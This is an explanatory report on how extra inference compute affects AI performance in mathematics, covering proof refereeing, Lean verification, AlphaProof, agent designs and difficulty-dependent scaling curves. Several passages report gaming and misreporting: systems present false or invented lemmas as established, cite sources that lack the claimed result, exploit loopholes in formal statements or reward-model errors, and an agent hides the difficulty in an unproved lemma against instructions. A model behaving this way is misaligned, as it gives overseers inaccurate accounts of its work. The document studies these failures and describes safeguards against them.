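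Spending a lot did not guarantee success. Humanize cost slightly more than ProofCouncil in the third round, and all of its submissions contained major errors. The most expensive entry in the second round, at $4,799, was a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. The referees passed its solutions to the first two problems but rejected its solution to the third, which relied on a false lemma. The harness had presented the lemma as a consequence of published results, but the referees constructed a counterexample. Princeton's harness, which had software faults during the run, tried to prove the opposite of the right answer to problem 1.

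Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions called a key claim standard without proving it, or cited papers that did not contain it. These errors are hard for a model to catch by rereading its own proof, since nothing on the page is visibly wrong. Feng and colleagues found that training Aletheia to search the web greatly reduced citations of papers that don't exist. But it still sometimes cited real papers for theorems they don't contain, so a verifier has to read the source as well as the proof.

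Model verifiers may also explain a more striking score on the second batch. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits a system called Ansatz with passing all ten problems, including the one in metric geometry, though its result on one was only partial. Models judged whether the other nine proofs were complete. The result came out in October, four months after First Proof published the human solutions, and it is not comparable to scores from expert referees.

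Comparisons between the second and third rounds also need care because, as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, both the problems and the marking changed. In the third round, a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. If a wrong proof lost as many points as a right one gained, a system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong. Only 27% of the proofs accepted by the verifier in the first calculation are correct, so a system relying on that verifier would do best to submit nothing.

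Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems blank, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten, and three failed.

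## What changes when a computer checks every proof?

If a model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer checks every step and almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a search can run for days without anyone reading its output. But people must check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and the model has to spend tokens on details that an informal proof would leave out.

### What the checker guarantees

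A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. The proof is a series of commands, called tactics, and after each one Lean shows which goals remain. A placeholder called "sorry" closes a goal without proving it, so a model can sketch a proof first and fill the gaps later. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof, which must not contain placeholders.

A model searching for a proof may find a loophole instead. Comparator, the checker Epoch AI uses for its Erdős problems, guards against this. It requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, so a model cannot redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. It also replays the whole proof through the kernel, because a submission can switch off the kernel's check when it first compiles. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

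No proof checker can verify that a formal statement matches the intended problem. The divisor exercise requires two different numbers, one of which divides the other. If a Lean version left out the word "different", Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every number divides itself.

Mistakes like this are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 Lean statements, reports that contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful ones. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match the original. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended.

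Sometimes a problem's original wording is ambiguous. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two Erdős problems that asked about the "density" of a set without saying which kind. An AI agent settled both under one reading. After the wording was changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, the agent solved the new versions too.

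Proof search tends to succeed on faulty statements, because an accidental loophole is usually easier to find than the solution to an open problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formalised conjectures have loopholes, and a system exploits all 20 and solves 2% of the other 980. About half of its proofs would then settle the wrong question. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found several faulty statements because their system produced short disproofs of them. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem whose Lean version lacked a hypothesis.

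Still, checking a statement is much less work than refereeing a proof, because the statement is usually short and a reader has to check it only once, however many attempts the model makes. The system can also help with the check. Before attempting a conjecture about a sequence of integers, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms.

### How extra attempts become solved problems

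If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier that accepts even 1% of wrong proofs will accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. Practically every proof that Lean accepts is correct, so 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of a proof that nobody has to referee.

Lean can also check unfinished proofs, which stops errors from accumulating. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model that checks only its finished 300-step proofs needs about 20 attempts, or 6,000 steps, to get one right. If it checks each step immediately and redoes the ones that fail, it needs about 303 steps. This assumes that the model's approach can work and that another try will fix a failed step. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help finish the proof.

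A search can continue for as long as the budget allows because no person has to judge the proofs. Moalla and colleagues' longest successful attempt ran for 95 hours. A later run can also build on an earlier one. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proving service, reports that restarting from saved work raised the share of proved statements from 83.4% to 94.2%. The model's writing took 86% of the running time and Lean's checking only 9%, so checking was not the bottleneck.

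Returns still diminish when the verifier is reliable. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results for the Aleph Prover system on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate contest. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others if the average cost covers all 672 problems.

| Spending limit per problem | Problems solved | Average cost per problem | Cost per additional solved problem |
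|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 (74%) | $23 | $31 |
| $400 | 637 (95%) | $54 | about $150 |
| $1,400 | 668 (99%) | $68 | about $300 |

When a computer checks every proof, each additional solution takes more compute than the earlier ones, but the user can rely on it. In the Large Language Monkeys experiment, which had no such check, the chosen answers barely improved beyond 100 attempts.

### AlphaProof: learning from variants of the problem

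AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for Lean proofs one step at a time. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the language model and made it better at harder problems.

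On the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues this training after it has received the question. It works in a loop:

1. It generates variants of the target problem.
2. It searches for proofs or disproofs of the target and the variants.
3. It uses the proofs that Lean accepts to update the language model's parameters.
4. It searches again with the updated model, until it solves the target or runs out of budget.

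*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. Inference-time compute usually means computation with fixed parameters, but here the model's parameters change while it works on the problem.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If the success rate p on the target is one in a million, the model will almost never earn a reward. But it may be able to prove a variant, such as a special case, and learning to do so may raise p on the target. AlphaProof uses compute to raise p in this way, whereas repeated sampling only adds attempts at a fixed p. The method depends on a strict verifier, since a model trained against a lenient one could learn to write convincing wrong proofs.

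At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

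Searching for longer without the extra training brings modest gains. *Formal Conjectures* tested a slightly improved AlphaProof on 100 statements that were not open problems. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of them with 1,000 simulations (steps of its tree search) per problem and 48.7% with 16,000. That is an average gain of about 1.4 percentage points per doubling, though two measurements are too few to show how the gain changes as the search gets longer.

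*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench with reinforcement learning on each problem, using about 500 TPU-days per problem. A TPU is a Google AI chip, so one chip would need more than 16 months for each problem. *NanoProof* (2026) puts AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days. At 500 TPU-days per problem, a test of 244 problems would take 122,000 TPU-days, so AlphaProof can use more compute on one test than it did in that stage of training.

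Much cheaper methods have since overtaken it on this test. Moalla and colleagues' h1, a simple loop around a general language model, solved 89% of PutnamBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues price TPU time at about $2.20 an hour, so 500 TPU-days would cost roughly $26,000. The chips may differ, but not by enough to close the gap.

### AlphaProof Nexus: a language model in a loop with Lean

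AlphaProof Nexus, a framework from Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, relies mainly on a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model starts from a Lean file with "sorry" in place of the proof. It reasons about the problem, edits and compiles the file, and uses any error message to guide the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, or "episode", the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file.

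Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four agents built around this loop:

| Agent | What it adds to the basic loop |
|---|---|
| A (basic) | Nothing; separate loops share no information |
| B | The model can send unproved steps to AlphaProof |
| C | Loops share a pool of draft proofs, which a cheaper model ranks |
| D (full) | Both AlphaProof and the shared pool |

They ran agent D on all 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures contained at the time, with up to 3,000 episodes for each. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes the 344 failures, so it understates the full cost of finding the nine. The nine statements come from seven problems, and some are parts or variants of those problems. Epoch AI counts four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

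Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the simpler agents on the same nine statements, and agent A solved all of them. In a cost comparison on six of the statements, agent D was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but about twice as expensive on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor agent A with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine, so the strength of the language model seems to have mattered more than the rest of the system.

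The comparison is probably biased toward agent D, because the test includes only problems that agent D had already solved and so omits any that only agent A could solve. The reported costs also cover only groups of attempts that produced a proof. If every attempt cost $100 and one in five succeeded, this measure would give $100 per proof, although the average amount spent per proof would be $500.

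Moalla and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with h1, also using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the six problems, one long h1 attempt had an 82.5% chance of success, and successful attempts cost $121 on average. Agent D reached 76% at $317, and three attempts by agent A reached 75.4% at $191. These figures omit problem 125, where all 16 h1 attempts ended because Lean timed out. Counting it as a failure would lower h1's average to about 69%.

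One long h1 attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% for $138, including the cost of failures, while three shorter attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. But at larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one. A long attempt can keep its verified lemmas and change its approach, but it can also get stuck where a fresh start would not.

Elaborate agents do not generally beat simple ones, though agent D kept an advantage on problem 125. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested simple agents on the 492 conjectures about integer sequences that Tsoukalas and colleagues had translated. According to Epoch AI, adding subagents and a library of papers made no difference to accuracy on these conjectures.

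However, the design of the simple loop matters. With the same model and a $20 limit, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 lets the model make small edits and see the result of each. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations, 42% stopped at an invalid library import, an error that doesn't show whether the mathematics is right.

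The failures of AlphaProof Nexus show the limits of Lean's feedback. Agent D often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target slightly reworded, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it described unproved lemmas as established results that were in fact invented. The referees in First Proof found similar gaps in written proofs, where they were easy to overlook. In Lean, the "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof remains in the file, and the checker rejects the proof.

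### The cost of formal detail

A mathematician writing a proof on paper can call a step routine or cite a known theorem, but a model writing in Lean has to justify that step from what is already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. If the theorem is missing, the model must first prove it in Lean, which Epoch AI notes may take more work than the argument itself. Formal Conjectures has needed 251 files of additional definitions and lemmas. AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed.

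Translating a finished proof can also be a large project. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised two research papers on Erdős problems. One problem took 3,988 lines of Lean, another took 8,513, and two more took 14,592 together. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that a system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines to verify prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.

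In late 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* described a "heavy performance tax" on writing proofs that a computer can check. DeepSeekMath-V2, writing ordinary proofs, had scored almost perfectly on the 2024 Putnam contest, while AlphaProof had solved little more than half of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. The gap has since almost closed on undergraduate contests. Two systems, h1 with GPT-5.5 and Eureka with a cheap open-weight model, each solve 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

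Much of the improvement comes from working with Lean interactively. On the 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single response and 68% when it could use Lean's tools over many turns. But relying on Lean to catch every mistake can be wasteful. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of 100 Putnam problems at $20.63 each. At high effort it solved 99 at $5.34 each, because the model reasoned more before each edit and compiled far less often.

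### Lean throughout, or prose first?

A system can avoid some formal detail by finding a proof in prose and translating it afterwards. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, one model writes a proof in prose, and another turns it into a Lean sketch with at least three unproved lemmas. A third tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean. If it disproves a lemma, the system revises the sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system writes a prose proof of that lemma and divides it further.

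Whether this saves money depends on how much more an attempt costs in Lean. The earlier model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If a prose attempt costs $1 and a formalisation costs $20, a hundred prose attempts leave an average of 6.7 candidates, of which 1.8 are correct. Formalising all of them brings the total to $234, or $130 per proved theorem, assuming every correct proof can be formalised. If an attempt in Lean costs $10 and succeeds equally often, a theorem costs $500. But Lean's feedback may raise the success rate, and at 10% the cost falls to $100.

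On contest problems, writing a full prose proof first seems to offer little advantage now. Goedel-Architect, a more elaborate system that starts from prose proofs, solved 597 PutnamBench problems in the best of four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated $1.47 per problem. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one run at $1.08 per problem. The contrast is only partial, because the model in h1 also reasons in prose before it edits the Lean file.

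The Numina system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest with the help of a prose prover, but only four without it. The full system also used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so the gain may come from those additional models. GPT-5.2 alone solved all 12 in h1.

Prose proofs still have an advantage in areas that Mathlib covers poorly, because a mathematician can use a correct argument before anyone has formalised it. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a partial solution to Erdős problem 539 that experts checked by hand. An AI coding agent then formalised the main ingredients. But if an attempt to formalise a prose proof fails, the user may not know whether the argument is wrong or just hard to translate. A system that works in Lean throughout leaves verified lemmas and an exact list of what remains unproved. Collaborators of Tsoukalas and colleagues found even failed attempts useful for this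 reason.

A Lean proof may also need to be translated back into ordinary mathematical prose. For Erdős problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) then rewrote that proof for human readers. The problem's original wording was vague, so mathematicians also had to decide which version of it the proof answered.

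## How do the returns change with the difficulty of the problem?

Extra tokens help most on problems that a model solves some of the time. They add little on problems it nearly always or almost never solves. Some studies find the largest gains on hard problems, while others find almost none there. Both findings can be right because researchers define "hard" differently.

### Difficulty relative to the model

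A problem that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so researchers often measure difficulty by the model's own per-attempt success rate, p. If a perfect verifier picks out any correct attempt, moving from one attempt to k attempts raises the chance of success by

gain = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k

The table gives this gain in percentage points.

| Success rate per attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
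|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 46 | 70 | 70 |
| 3% | 8 | 36 | 97 |
| 0.3% | 1 | 4 | 53 |
| 0.003% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gain from k attempts is largest when the success rate of a single attempt is p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 37% for four attempts, 17% for 16 and about 2% for 256. The problems that benefit most therefore get harder as the number of attempts grows. If a problem has a 3% success rate, for example, four attempts will probably all fail, but the gain from 256 attempts is close to its maximum.

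Longer reasoning probably follows a similar pattern. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places ability and difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, uses this theory and treats each effort level of a model as a separate test-taker. Going from medium to high effort raised quantitative reasoning ability by 0.22 on average. Under the simple formula above, that gain would raise a 50% chance of success to 55%, a 95% chance to 96%, and a 1% chance to 1.2%.

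### Five levels of difficulty

Most later work on this question builds on Snell, Lee and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (2025). They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that predates reasoning models, on 500 MATH questions. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five levels by success rate. These levels predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own human-assigned ratings.

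One use of the compute was search guided by a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. In best-of-N, PaLM 2-S* generated N complete solutions, and the ratings were used to choose which answer to return. In beam search, it generated several versions of the next step, and those with the highest ratings were kept and extended.

On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256 solutions. It seems to have exploited errors in the ratings, since some of its solutions repeated steps that added nothing and others stopped after one or two steps. On levels three and four, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, probably because the model rarely found the right answer on its own and the ratings could guide it. On level five, no method made meaningful progress.

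Snell and colleagues also tested revision, training PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Because the earlier answers in its training data were always wrong, the model turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones when it revised them. They therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions, instead of taking the last. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to one chain, while harder questions did better with several separate chains. A first answer to an easy question is often nearly right and only needs repair, but on a harder question the approach itself may be wrong, and a new chain can try a different one.

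Snell and colleagues then chose the best method for each level of difficulty. With revision, this matched or beat ordinary best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples where best-of-N needed 256. With search, 16 samples did nearly as well as 64. These savings don't count the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty, which is eight times the 256 that best-of-N needed. To save compute overall, a user would need a way to judge difficulty with far fewer samples.

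### Extra tokens or a larger model?

The same study compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues matched total compute, including training. A larger model costs more to train as well as to run, so the smaller model's allowance per question depends on how much people will use it. They counted six operations per parameter for each training token and four for each token written in use, two of which cover the verifier. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its compute per question by

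M + 1.5 × (training tokens / tokens written in use) × (M − 1)

For M = 14, this is about 258 when the models generate 0.08 inference tokens per training token, 63 when they generate 0.4, and 16 when they generate 11.

With revision and the largest allowance, the smaller model's accuracy on easy questions was 21.6% higher than the larger model's, in relative terms. It was 3.5% higher on medium questions with the middle allowance and 37.2% lower on hard questions with the smallest. With search, the smaller model did worse in all three cases, and its accuracy was 19.1% higher, 35.6% lower and 52.9% lower than the larger model's. The larger model was generally more accurate on hard questions, although the smaller one was somewhat more accurate when it used revision with the 258-fold allowance.

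PaLM 2-S* is far behind current models, but a recent comparison also favours the stronger model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheap reasoning models on 60 competition problems. Each model first answered each problem once, with up to 131,072 output tokens. It then had up to four times that budget to write three answers and choose one. The extra compute raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points (95% interval: 0.3 to 7.7).

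The best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved from 46 problems to 52. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer per problem. Generating three answers with Flash and choosing one cost $0.176 per problem at DeepSeek's peak prices and $0.088 at off-peak prices, compared with $0.103 for Opus.

Part of the low return came from choosing wrong answers over right ones. Another model, Qwen3-Next, wrote at least one right answer to 38 problems but chose a right answer for only 30, one fewer than it had solved when it wrote just one answer per problem.

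### When hard questions gain the most

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the largest gains on hard questions. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects besides mathematics. They had the model answer each question 20 times and called the question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right, hard if fewer than 25% were, and medium otherwise. They averaged the results of voting, self-revision, and two arrangements in which several copies of the model read one another's answers.

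| Questions | One answer | 15–20 times the compute | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 points | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 points | 10% |

The order reverses in the last column, which is calculated from the others and shows the share of errors removed. Extra compute removed about two in five errors on easy questions but only one in ten on hard ones. It adds the most right answers on medium and hard questions, but may still be worthwhile on easy ones for someone who needs a very low error rate.

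The result is compatible with the lack of progress on Snell and colleagues' level five. A question that Llama answers correctly 20% of the time counts as hard here, but a few more attempts would often produce a correct answer. Level five contained only the fifth of questions with the lowest success rates, which PaLM 2-S* probably almost never answered correctly.

The 9.0-point gain may also be too high. A question that Llama answers correctly 30% of the time has a 24% chance of getting four or fewer right answers in 20, which would put it in the hard group by chance. If the 8.4% comes from the same 20 answers, it understates Llama's accuracy on such questions, and part of the gain is regression to the mean. Guessing also matters because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random choice would get about 10% right, slightly more than Llama got on the hard group with one answer.

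Some evidence also suggests that long reasoning suits hard problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared long and short answers on AIME and a graduate-level science test. On the harder half of the problems, 45% of Qwen3-32B's long answers were correct, compared with 22% of its short ones. On the easier half, 63% of its long answers were correct, compared with 75% of its short ones. DeepSeek R1's short answers, however, were more accurate on both halves.

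Because the models chose their own lengths in this comparison, unlucky starts could make long answers look worse than they are, but not better, so this bias cannot explain Qwen3-32B's gain on hard problems. The gain fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the best token budget for R1-32B rose with the difficulty rating of MATH problems.

### When researchers control the difficulty

Competition problems differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of nine models and eight tasks, isolated difficulty by including tasks for which a program can generate problems of any size. One is the travelling salesman problem, in which the model has to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Adding cities makes the problem harder.

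On an easy set of these problems, repeated calls raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 95%, counting a problem as solved if any call produced the right answer. On a hard set, which differed only in the size of the problems, repeated calls brought no significant improvement.

On routing problems, reasoning models used more tokens as the number of cities grew, but their token use levelled off after about the sixth level of difficulty while their accuracy kept falling. In a calendar-planning task, token use kept rising with difficulty and accuracy held up better. Models may therefore fail on the largest routes partly because their token use stops growing, although the study did not test whether making them use more would help.

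The ease of checking a solution may be another reason. Balachandran and colleagues also tested 3SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Going through the list is enough to check a proposed solution, whereas confirming that a route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it. The researchers suggest that this difference helps explain why reasoning models did better on harder 3SAT problems.

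The difficulty of a 3SAT problem depends on its number of conditions per variable as well as on its size. A problem with few conditions per variable usually has many solutions, and a solver soon finds a contradiction in one with very many. The hardest random problems fall in between, at about 4.26 conditions per variable.

A problem can also be easier for a model than for a person if the model saw it in training. Llama 3.1 405B solved 40% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% of those from 2025. Most of the drop is probably because the model's training included many of the older problems, though the newer ones may also be somewhat harder. Difficulty ratings based on human results don't account for the model's prior exposure to a problem.

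### Tokens compared with human solving time

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied how many more tokens a model needs when a problem takes a person ten times as long. Project Euler is a website of computational mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer that people usually find by combining a mathematical idea with a computer program. The site records how long after a problem's publication each user solved it.

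The study tested a conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that, as proofs get longer, the time a machine needs to find them grows much faster than the time a person needs. Holmes and Schmitt analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems. They took the average of the five fastest human times as the measure of difficulty, using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors. For each model, they divided the output tokens from all its attempts at a problem by the number of right answers, so the cost of failures counted too. They then fitted

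tokens per success = a × (human time)^b

The exponent b was below one in 20 of the 25 fits, whereas a value above one would support Gowers. For GPT-5.4, b was 0.644, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens per success. The multiple was about 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But each fit excluded the problems that the model solved in fewer than half its attempts. On those problems, the compute spent on many failures is divided among few successes, so excluding them removes the problems with the highest compute per success, most of which are among the hardest. GPT-5.4's exponent was 0.510 with a stricter cut-off of 75% and 0.752 with a looser one of 25%. For the three strongest models, the exponent stayed below one at every cut-off, so the filter alone may not explain the result. But the filter clearly lowers the exponent, and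 no cut-off can include a problem that the model never solved, because the compute per success is infinite.

Holmes and Schmitt also measured how often models succeeded, without the 50% filter. Success rates fell roughly exponentially with the time people needed, and GPT-5.4's halved about every 4.1 hours. If that continued, the average number of attempts per success would double at the same rate, and a problem that took the fastest people 24 hours would need about 60 attempts. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power law, so an exponent below one can hold only where the model still succeeds fairly often. The extrapolation is shaky because only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the time at which GPT-5.4's success rate fell to half.

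The exponent could also be low for less interesting reasons. Suppose a model spends 10,000 tokens on routine checks on every problem, and the real work takes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and 100,000 on one that takes people a hundred times as long. The total rises only tenfold, from 11,000 to 110,000, so the exponent is 0.5 even though the real work grew in proportion to human time. Models also write programs much faster than people do, which could make them look efficient on problems where people spend most of their time programming. Neither the low exponent nor its explanation necessarily applies to long proofs.

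### Why scaling curves are often straight

Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A wide spread of success rates across problems can produce this pattern, and a similar argument applies to longer reasoning.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, define a scaling curve by recording the number of tokens at which each attempt first succeeds. The score at a given budget is the share of attempts that have passed this threshold. To simplify, suppose that each problem has one fixed threshold τ. Then

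score(T) = share of problems with τ ≤ T

Now suppose the thresholds are spread evenly over six powers of ten, from 1,000 tokens to a billion. A sixth of the problems need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, another sixth need between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore solves about 17% more of the problems. More generally, if thresholds are spread evenly over w powers of ten starting at 10^m, then between the two ends

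score(T) = (log₁₀ T − m) / w

This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a gain of 1/w for each tenfold increase. The line can arise even if nothing about the model's reasoning is logarithmic, and it ends when no unsolved problems remain.

The slope therefore depends on the test as well as the model. If half the problems on another test were easy enough to solve within 1,000 tokens and the rest had the same even spread, the same model would gain only about 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

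In practice, a problem has no sharp threshold, because luck affects when a model solves it. If a model makes separate attempts, each with a low chance of success, the chance that it has solved the problem rises from 10% to 90% over about a 22-fold increase in attempts. Each threshold is therefore spread over more than one power of ten. When the thresholds of different problems span many powers of ten, the average solve rate plotted against the logarithm of compute is still nearly a straight line in the middle.

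*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that one can also, in principle, work backwards from the curve for repeated attempts to the spread of difficulty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) derives similar curves from a more detailed model, in which reasoning is a random search through skills.

### S-shaped curves and plateaus

Thresholds can be unevenly spread, so the table compares three invented tests. In the first, the thresholds are spread evenly from 1,000 tokens to a billion. In the second, their logarithms follow a bell curve centred on a million tokens, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The third has two clusters: half its problems need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and 40% need between 10 million and 100 million. The model can never solve the remaining 10%.

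| Token budget | Even spread | Bell curve | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 16% | 50% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 67% | 84% | 50% |
| 100 million | 83% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The model scores 50% on all three tests at a million tokens, but the next tenfold increase adds 17 points on one, 34 on another and nothing on the third. When difficulty follows a bell curve, the score traces an S-shape, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Someone who measured only the middle would see a nearly straight line and expect it to continue. When the problems fall into two clusters of difficulty, the score stays flat from 10,000 tokens to 10 million, and someone who stopped at a million would wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

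A bell curve may be a more natural assumption than an even spread for the logarithm of the tokens each problem needs. The number of tokens depends on several factors that multiply together, such as how many approaches the model has to try, how long each one takes and how often it carries out the right one correctly. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Test designers can flatten the curve by choosing problems from a wide range of difficulty levels.

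The Project Euler results suggest that thresholds may be closer together than human difficulty implies. With GPT-5.4's exponent of 0.644, problems whose human solving times differ by a factor of 100 differ by a factor of only about 19 in tokens per success. On a test whose problems spanned that range, most of the improvement would come within roughly that 19-fold increase in tokens. The curve would then flatten, and the problems left unsolved would be those the model rarely solves.

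Measured curves vary as much as those in the invented examples. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens, counting input and output, raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models, so about 12% of the attempts had thresholds in that range. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to ten million added only 0.3 points. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. The researchers also counted an attempt as successful if any answer the model submitted was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

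They counted a curve as having reached a plateau if it grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. On FrontierMath, each curve is based on 60 attempts, so one late success adds 1.7 points over the last doubling, equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A single lucky attempt can therefore decide whether a curve counts as having reached a plateau.

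A curve can also flatten either because the remaining problems are too hard for the model or because the model has already solved most of them. On a long simulated cyberattack, McFadyen and colleagues saw plateaus for both Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on it, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest. Sonnet probably could not get past the harder stages, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of them. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* reports the first kind of plateau on questions about images, where 85% of the cases classed as limited by a ceiling stayed below 20% accuracy even at the highest compute tested. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

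## Do stronger models gain more from extra tokens?

Stronger models usually gain more from extra tokens on hard problems, provided the tokens go into one long attempt. Newer models keep finding solutions at budgets where older ones have levelled off. But they gain less than older models from splitting the tokens among separate attempts, and they gain little from extra compute once a test becomes easy for them. The evidence is stronger for software and hacking tasks than for mathematics, where the best study covers only 12 problems.

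A model can also seem to gain more simply because a test's difficulty suits its level. The table shows four invented models taking the same test, each needing a tenth as many tokens per problem as the one above it. For each model, the tokens needed per problem follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of one power of ten.

| Tokens needed for the median problem | Score at 1 million tokens | Score at 10 million | Gain |
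|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2% | 16% | 14 points |
| 10 million | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| 1 million | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 100,000 | 84% | 98% | 14 points |

The gain between two token budgets rises with model strength and then falls, even though all four scaling curves have the same shape. A larger gain is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its tokens better. Comparing whole curves is more informative.

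### Six models on FrontierMath

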